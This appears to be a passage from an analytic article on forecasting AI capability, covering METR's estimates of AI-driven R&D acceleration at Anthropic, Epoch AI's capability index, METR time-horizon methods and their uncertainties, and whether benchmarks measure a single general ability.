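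Claude Opus 4.7, the next model, released later in April, seemed to support the view that Mythos Preview was an exception. It was about one point above the line through Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.6, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead at the earlier pace. However, Opus 4.7 did not set a new record, so the slope ratio could not include it.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card for a later model, one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models, put the ratio at about 1.7. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.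 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR staff also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that AECI scores since October 2025 rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025.

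Progress was already fast during the comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, so the ratio measures a second acceleration on top of the one in spring 2024.

Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The published AECI trend is therefore only part of METR's case.

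A one-off jump and a lasting change of slope lead to very different forecasts. For example, take an old trend of 15 points a year and a jump of six points:

| What happened | Gain after one year | Gain after two years |
|---|---|---|
| A jump, then the old slope | 21 | 36 |
| No jump, 1.9 times the old slope | 29 | 57 |
| A jump, then 1.63 times the old slope | 30 | 55 |

The last row follows a suggestion by dprkay (2026) in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong post that redraws METR's graph. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the points quite well. It is hard to distinguish from METR's steeper line because they lead to almost the same gains for two years, as the table shows. The two suggest different causes, though, since a new, larger class of models could explain a jump but not the faster progress afterwards.

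The case for a single jump with no other change of pace is weaker. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue for such a jump at Mythos Preview, but thinks the internal models in METR's data rule it out.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the same assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That forecast assumes that each improvement will make the next one come sooner. Supporting it takes much more than a slope ratio of 1.9, which shows only that the pace has changed once.

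### The public index and the 2025 trend

METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

Public ECI scores suggest that part of Anthropic's acceleration also came from catching up with the frontier and then leading it. In Epoch AI's December 2025 table, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150, four points below the leader, Gemini 3 Pro. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 held the record with 174. Anthropic's best public model therefore gained 24 points in just under a year, or about 25 a year, which is about 1.9 times the rate of about 13 a year from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.5. The overall record rose by only 20 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Fable 5.2, a pace about 1.3 times the earlier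 trend of 15.5 points a year.

These ratios depend on single models at each end, and their scores come from fits made before and after the change of method that Barry describes. GPT-5 is a safer starting point for a forecast because its score is 150 by definition in both. The table extends two trends from GPT-5 to early November 2026, 15 months after its release:

| Trend | Points a year | Predicted record |
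|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, whole period | 13 (11 to 16) | 166 (163 to 170) |
| Epoch AI, after April 2024 | 15.5 (13 to 18) | 169 (166 to 173) |
| Actual record, Claude Fable 5.2 | 19 | 174 |

The actual record is above both ranges, about seven months ahead of Ho and colleagues' line and three to four months ahead of Epoch AI's steeper one. But the ranges allow only for uncertainty in the slope, not for the scatter of individual models around the trend. Stewart also judges Fable 5.2 to be above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra.

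Only the newest model is clearly above the trend. The previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, had a score of 169 in late October, almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line for that date, although it is somewhat further ahead of the line when placed at its earlier release date. One record-setting model can make a trend seem broken, as Mythos Preview did in April, so the next few models will show whether the public pace has changed too.

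Evidence from outside benchmarks also needs care. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd looked at the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company grew faster. A capability frontier can steepen in the same way when a faster-improving developer takes the lead.

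### Why a FrontierMath forecast missed by so much

Forecasts can also go wrong in converting capability into a benchmark score. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with the results. Most forecasters had expected too little progress, and superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, were among the furthest off. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

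That error of 62 percentage points is much larger than one would expect from the public index, which was only a few points above its trend. Todd's forecast did not come from the ECI, so the error can't be divided exactly among its causes. But some of it probably comes from a change in the test rather than from the models, because Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath's faulty problems in June 2026. Using the ECI's adjustment for those faults on the easier tiers, a score of 32% on the old version corresponds to 56% on sound problems. If Todd's forecast referred to the old version, the correction accounts for 24 of the 62 points.

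The benchmark's slope matters as well. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 88%, as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, had an ECI of 164, about 14 points above Opus 4.5. Starting from a score of 10%, a gain of 14 points leads to very different predictions:

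| Slope of the benchmark | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| 0.08, as for WeirdML | 25% |
| 0.21, as for ARC-AGI | 68% |
| 0.30 | 88% |

A forecaster who knew the future ECI exactly could still have missed the score by more than 60 points by choosing the wrong slope. If the 10% came from the uncorrected version of the test, the slope needed to reach 88% falls to about 0.25, which is still steeper than ARC-AGI's. Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating from a benchmark's own scores may work better than using the joined scale, but scores this low provide little to extrapolate from.

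Mathematical ability may also have grown faster than general capability. According to Lee, when GPT-6 Astra's overall ECI was 166, its score was 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone and 164 on software engineering. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.30, the four extra points in mathematics would raise a score from 60% to 83%.

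## 2025 to 2026: using human task length as the yardstick

On the ECI, a task is hard if models fail it. METR measures difficulty by how long skilled people take, so a task can have a known difficulty before any model has attempted it. This could help with the main problem in forecasting scores on harder benchmarks, which is that the only evidence of their difficulty comes from models that fail nearly everything. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, but by spring 2026 even its longest tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models.

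### Timing people and fitting the curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to complete the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. When METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

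Each model attempts every task several times. METR then fits an S-curve to that model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope. This is the ECI's curve, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. Since the human times already supply t, METR only has to fit h and β for each model. The horizon at any other success rate p is

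horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

In March 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success and 70 minutes for 80%, which implies a β of about 0.6. The fitted curve gives these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |
| 124 hours | 20% |

METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the results. On this curve, the 99% horizon would be 19 seconds.

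A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long a model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, the model always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

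### Why hours might extend further than scores

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores may only rank models, in which case they can't show how fast AI is improving. Human task length is at least measured in hours, a fixed unit that means something outside the test.

Measuring tasks by how long they take people also lets forecasters describe tests that nobody has built yet. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the AI systems of 2035, because benchmarks hard enough to challenge them don't exist. But a forecast that models will complete half of all 160-hour software tasks already has a clear meaning. A task that takes people 160 hours has a known place on METR's scale even if every model fails it.

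A forecast also requires that human time predict how hard tasks are for models, and that this relation still hold for tasks longer than any METR has tested. The relation differs between fields, and METR expects horizons to vary by orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that METR's curve and a different one ranked models in much the same order on Project Euler's mathematical programming puzzles and gave roughly comparable horizons. The paper still treats those horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the kind of task and on the people who provide the human times.

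METR extends the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. It doesn't fit an S-curve because growth in the horizon shows no sign of slowing, so the data can't show where the curve would level off.

### A larger suite and a steeper trend

The original suite had 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of these and relied on estimates for the rest. The extra tasks still made the results more precise, narrowing the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes.

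The change also made the trend steeper. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% to 214 minutes, while two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes. Since the weaker models moved down and the stronger ones moved up, the line between them rose faster:

| Suite | Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
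| Original | 2023 onwards | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Original | 2024 onwards | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Expanded | 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Expanded | 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The trend therefore still depends on the choice of tasks, even when measured in hours. It also depends on the period chosen. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of 12 hours, and reaching 160 hours from there takes 3.7 doublings. On the expanded suite, the trend since 2024 would reach 160 hours in January 2027, and the trend since 2023 would reach it in June 2027. The 196-day doubling time would put it in February 2028.

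### The 16-hour limit

Forecasts of the horizon itself soon proved too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January prediction that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. By March, Cotra expected the year-end horizon to exceed 100 hours, but doubted that METR could produce enough suitable tasks to measure it.

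The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and never solved the other five.

The fitted curve also shows the shortage of long tasks. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6's predicted success rate at that length is still 37%. To find the task length at which its success rate falls to 20%, METR would need tasks about four times as long. If a model solved every task, METR would learn only a lower limit on h, as with a perfect score on any benchmark.

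On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the current task suite. This was the last result METR added before it introduced new tasks in November.

### How analysis choices move the estimate

Near the end of the suite, the estimates depend more on statistical assumptions. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalised steep slopes. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable changes, and most of them lowered the horizons further:

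| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leave out the public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, generally within 5 to 10% for other models |
| Cap task lengths at eight hours | 10 to 15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Roughly 25 to 40% lower for Opus 4.6, but very uncertain |

The curve matters because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. A steep S-curve predicts almost certain success on a one-minute task, so even a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower. Without very long tasks to constrain the other end, a shallower slope can move the 50% point to a longer time. METR demonstrated this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change made its record strictly better.

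A curve with one slope shared by all models made the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 is a little over eight hours. The curve's better predictions are a good reason to prefer this lower figure, though it is well inside the original interval.

A handful of results can change a horizon estimate substantially. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7.2. Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. The model also does well on similar optimisation tasks, so the gain is probably real, but it could be misleading about the model's ability on long tasks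 in general.

Errors in the task lengths are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are more likely to be overestimates, which makes a strong model appear able to handle longer tasks than it can. To estimate the size of this bias, METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error.

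The correction reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7.6 hours on the standard curve. When METR also left out the public tasks, four different curves gave 5.2 to 5.6 hours, around the bottom of the original interval. But the correction is an extrapolation beyond the data, and METR could not rule out that the true bias is zero. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

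### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting.

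Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, growing roughly tenfold a year. That doubling time is between the expanded suite's two estimates. It is also close to the 4.1 months implied by Ho and colleagues' conversion from capability to time horizon, though they had fitted that conversion to METR's earlier results. A 40-hour week is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, but well below the 100 hours Cotra expected in March.

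Progress is harder to express in hours when a task requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers didn't consider any of the results useful. They rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This is an improvement, but two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a growth rate. The bar must also be fairly low if a model can pass it without producing a useful evaluation. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

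Newsroom America reports a similar gap at OpenAI, where models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October, the company's agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks unaided, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The 50% horizon on that kind of work would be a few hours at most, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that a week-long horizon on automatically scored tasks is weak evidence of how models would perform on week-long projects at a company.

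### Does a tenfold increase always mean the same thing?

METR's chart gives equal space to every doubling of task length, so an increase from three minutes to 30 looks the same as one from 30 minutes to five hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used results from 26 models on the 228 tasks to test whether these steps are equally hard for models.

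METR assumes that difficulty for models rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a curve that could never fall but could be steep in some places and flat in others. The fuller of their two versions let each task's difficulty differ from the average for its length. They also allowed for similarities between related tasks and between repeated attempts at the same task. Repeated attempts are far from independent. METR's assumptions implied that a model would get the same result on every attempt at about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%.

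The fitted difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 30-minute task was, on average, hardly harder for models than a 2-minute one. Suppose difficulty usually rises by one unit each time human time doubles, but by only half a unit in total between 2 and 30 minutes. A half-unit improvement could then take a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30, a 15-fold increase. Elsewhere, the same improvement would lengthen the horizon by only 41%.

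Nguyen and Fithian checked both versions on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Both did better than METR's best-predicting curve, the one with a shared slope, on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the correction matters more for the history of the trend than for the latest models. Some of the corrected horizons for those older models fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

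Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, without converting them into hours. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the published horizons on a logarithmic scale, and closer to them than their own corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore show relative ability well even where its labels in minutes are wrong. That makes it more like the ECI than it first appears, although the ECI draws on many more kinds of task.

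This also weakens the case for using human time to extrapolate. Forecasters can time people on harder tasks, but they also need to know how human time converts into difficulty for models. They estimate this from models that solve some tasks and fail others, and no such evidence exists for tasks far beyond the frontier. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the line to stay straight above 30 hours. If it flattens again, a modest gain in ability could increase horizons sharply. If it steepens, horizons could almost stop growing while ability continues to improve.

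In other fields, the relation between human time and difficulty can be weak. Nguyen and Fithian recount that METR found a weak relation when it tried the method on video understanding, and that other researchers found the same on a broad range of economic tasks.

Cotra gives a reason to expect another flat stretch. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide because each step depends on the one before. A month of software work can usually be divided among people working at the same time, and a year of work almost always can. METR already treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as one 1,000-hour task. A large software project may similarly be a collection of shorter tasks, though less cleanly separated. If so, models that can reliably finish 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others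 doing it.

Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they are working on, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that a team can split up and finish quickly would then count as easier than one that takes just as much work but has to be done in order.

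### Errors in human times and the cost of measuring them

The unit also depends on how accurately people's times reflect a task's length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in late November without treating those times as exact. The analysis allowed for tasks with few human attempts, tasks nobody had finished and failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. Allowing for uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

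The doubling time is more stable because an error that multiplies every task length by the same number moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the estimated date when models reach a given horizon by about four months. That error is modest for a long-range forecast but large for judging whether today's models can do tasks that take a person one day or two.

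An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people on harder tasks. If the people who did the hard tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones, METR would have recorded the hard tasks as half their proper length. An apparent eightfold increase in horizon might then be 16-fold, or four doublings in the same period instead of three. The true doubling time would be a quarter shorter than the published one.

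METR estimates task lengths from successful attempts alone, which causes another bias. People who give up have often already spent a long time on the task, so leaving them out makes it look shorter. Including the failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Correcting for random errors in task lengths has the opposite effect, and lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%. The two effects would roughly cancel out if they multiplied, but they come from separate analyses and may not combine that way.

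More human attempts would reduce these errors, but they are expensive on long tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of creating the tasks. With 160-hour tasks, this would take 16,000 hours, and each attempt would occupy someone for four working weeks. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, the human time needed to measure the same number of tasks at the frontier will also grow tenfold a year.

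To avoid new human studies, *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task difficulty from models' results, calibrates it against known human times, and uses it to predict how long people would take on other tasks. This makes it much cheaper to add a benchmark whose tasks models sometimes solve. For tasks that every model fails, though, the results give only a lower limit on difficulty, so they can't distinguish a task that would take a person two weeks from one that would take two months.

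## 2026: do harder benchmarks still measure the same ability?

A harder benchmark extends a capability scale only if it measures the same ability, or the same few abilities, as earlier benchmarks. Every scale that joins benchmarks depends on this assumption, which has become less safe because the newest tests use different kinds of tasks. GPQA Diamond is a set of exam questions, while tests added to the ECI in 2026 have models rebuild software or learn a board game.

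A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose models have two skills, knowledge and agency, which is the ability to carry out long tasks with tools. The best model gains one unit of knowledge and two units of agency every year. Old tests measure only knowledge and new ones only agency, both with a slope of 1. By year 2 the knowledge tests are nearly saturated, so testers switch. To link the two kinds of test, they run both on that year's best model and on a smaller version that is one unit weaker in each skill. The two models are equally far apart on both kinds of test, so the fit treats a unit of agency as equal to a unit of knowledge:

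| Year | Knowledge | Agency | Tests in use | Position on the joined scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Knowledge | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Knowledge | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Both | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | Agency | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | Agency | 6 |

The rate of progress on the joined scale doubles after year 2, although each skill improves at a constant rate. If agency had grown by half a unit a year, the rate would seem to halve.

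The bend also depends on which models link the tests. The best models of years 1 and 2 are one unit apart in knowledge and two units apart in agency. If testers had linked the tests with those two, the fit would have given the agency tests a slope of 2 and counted each later gain of two units as one, so the line would have stayed straight. Neither line is more correct, because both describe knowledge in the early years and agency in the later ones. Epoch AI's Bayesian fit pulls slopes towards a common value, so with few linking scores its result would probably fall between the two.

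*General capability* makes a similar argument by comparing the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of a point. The essay adds that models partly shape the benchmarks used to measure them. When developers start to build agents, people write tests for agents, and those tests enter the index.

### Evidence for a single ability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the same models, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Saturation distorts the relationship between raw scores but mostly preserves the order of the models, so rank correlation suits this comparison. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.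 The gap would probably be much wider if mathematics and coding were largely separate skills.

The ECI correlates even better with the individual benchmarks, with a median of 0.90 and a range of 0.46 to 0.96, partly because Epoch AI calculates the index from those benchmarks. Some of the pairwise correlations are based on little data, because two benchmarks needed only five models in common to be compared. With five models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9, and swapping the first and third lowers it to 0.6.

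A larger problem is that the benchmarks cover different ranges of models. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while one of the other benchmarks covers only models released since December 2024.

The effect can be large. Suppose a score on each of two benchmarks reflects a shared ability plus a skill specific to that benchmark, and the specific skills have a standard deviation of 1. Among models whose shared ability has a standard deviation of 3, the two benchmarks correlate at 0.9. Among frontier models, where that standard deviation might be only 0.5, they correlate at 0.2. So even with a median correlation of 0.73 over several years of models, benchmarks could rank the strongest models, the ones forecasters extrapolate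 from, very differently.

### The "Claudiness" component

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham, Epoch AI's head of benchmarks, applied principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI to look for what that single number leaves out. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each missing score using the five most similar models.

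The first component accounted for about half the variance, with fairly even positive weights on the main benchmarks. Burnham compared the other components with those from random data of the same shape, a check known as parallel analysis. The second component was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

That second component puts positive weight on tests where models operate a computer, do office tasks or run a factory in a video game. It puts negative weight on video understanding, visual puzzles and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Burnham first interpreted it as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. Then a colleague looked at the list and said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on the component were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. The component's size is uncertain because the method fills in missing scores using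 those of similar models, which can hide one model's peculiarities but can also exaggerate a pattern shared by a whole model family.

Later data support the pattern, at least for coding. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares models' general ECI with versions of the index limited to one field. In most generations, Claude models scored higher on software engineering than on the general index. Their shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general score.

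The choice of field can still decide which model leads. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 in software engineering. At the trend of 15.5 points a year, that three-point gap is a little over two months of progress, so a second dimension of this size hardly affects a forecast several years ahead. Epoch AI cautions, however, that specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field.

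Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark tables would look much the same in both worlds, but extrapolation would be riskier in the contingent one, where progress on existing tests gives little reason to expect progress on a new kind of task until developers invest in it.

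Burnham considers the Claude pattern slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' spending on specialised training data somewhat stronger evidence. A direct test would measure an unusual skill and see whether scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model.

### Adding people to the scale

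The single number fails more clearly when the scale includes people as well as models. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on questions like those in GPQA, while many models do the reverse. A single number can't reproduce both results, because whoever ranks higher on the scale is expected to score higher on every benchmark.

A four-axis extension of the ECI from August 2026 solves this by giving every test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the weighted sum of the abilities minus the benchmark's difficulty goes into the usual S-curve, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The fit includes nine human reference groups, from average people to committees of experts, alongside the models.

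The axes roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. The best models score above every human group on science but below human experts on puzzles. Their lead on science mostly reflects broad recall, since the tests reward knowledge of a whole field more than the ability to do research in it.

These four axes depend on the researchers' assumptions as well as the data. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced different axes. The runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently on the agentic axis, which shifted the predicted dates when models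 would overtake those groups by months or years.

The four-axis fit predicted left-out scores much better than a one-axis fit to the same data. But the data included people and puzzles that people find easy, a combination that one axis cannot fit. The result is good evidence against ranking people and models together on one axis, but much weaker evidence that describing models alone takes four axes.

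### One general ability plus something specific to each test

Average scores conceal whether the questions within a benchmark belong together. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, therefore used answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six possible structures for the abilities behind its six benchmarks:

| Structure | Misfit to the correlations (lower is better) | Accuracy on held-out answers (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
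|---|---|---|
| Unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability acting through one ability per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Related abilities, one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus related specific ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The accuracy column shows the chance that a structure gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. The last structure is the most flexible and fits the correlations best, but it predicts held-out answers poorly, which is a sign of overfitting. The structure with a general ability and unrelated specific abilities does well on both measures.

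This is fairly good news for joined scales, because one general ability reaches 0.90 by itself. But the specific part matters for linking, because a model can improve on an old benchmark through a skill that only that benchmark measures, which gives no reason to expect a better score on the next one. Hardy and colleagues also found groups of questions whose answers remained correlated after accounting for ability. These questions partly repeat one another, so a test contains less information than its length suggests.

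Their results do favour trends in the general ability over trends in raw scores. When they related raw scores to model size, the reliability of the slope was only 0.53, meaning the slope varied between groups of models and benchmarks by almost as much as its average. For the general ability, the reliability was 0.97. However, many of the leaderboard's 4,000 entries are modified copies of a few base models, so there are far fewer independent cases. The leaderboard also had no agentic tests, where the assumption of one ability is most in doubt.

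### Removing size and release date

A general ability in such data might be little more than model size, as Kearns objected about the first component of Ruan and colleagues. Kearns used the leaderboard's results for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and also tested latent factor models, which psychologists use for human test scores. These models separate ability from measurement error but ignore model size. In Kearns's own "structured capabilities" model, which predicted unseen benchmarks better than principal components did, size influences ability, and ability influences scores, with some error.

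Zhu (2026) recounts in *One Capability or Many?* that a single factor in the ordinary factor model explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared and closely followed the number of parameters. After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns's model also fitted the data better than the factor model after accounting for complexity.

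Removing the effect of model size lowers the correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, but it also removes some real differences in ability, because larger models are often more capable. Still, correlations across small and large models can't show whether two tests measure the same ability, because size could be raising two separate ones.

Frontier developers mostly keep their models' parameter counts secret, so Zhu used release dates instead. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and included 421 model configurations, counting different effort settings of a model separately. Zhu calls four of the 12 benchmarks economic because they imitate paid professional work or multi-step use of tools. The main tests used only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12. Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds in advance.

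In one test, Zhu examined whether the economic benchmarks form a group of their own and found that they did not. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, and the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered the leading factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, just short of the 15 that Zhu had predicted.

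In the other test, Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the remaining 11, once with a single general factor and once with three factors. Using three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), which is a little under 4% of the variance because Zhu had scaled the scores to a variance of 1. Three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks. A single factor therefore leaves out some information, but that information doesn't separate economic tests from academic ones.

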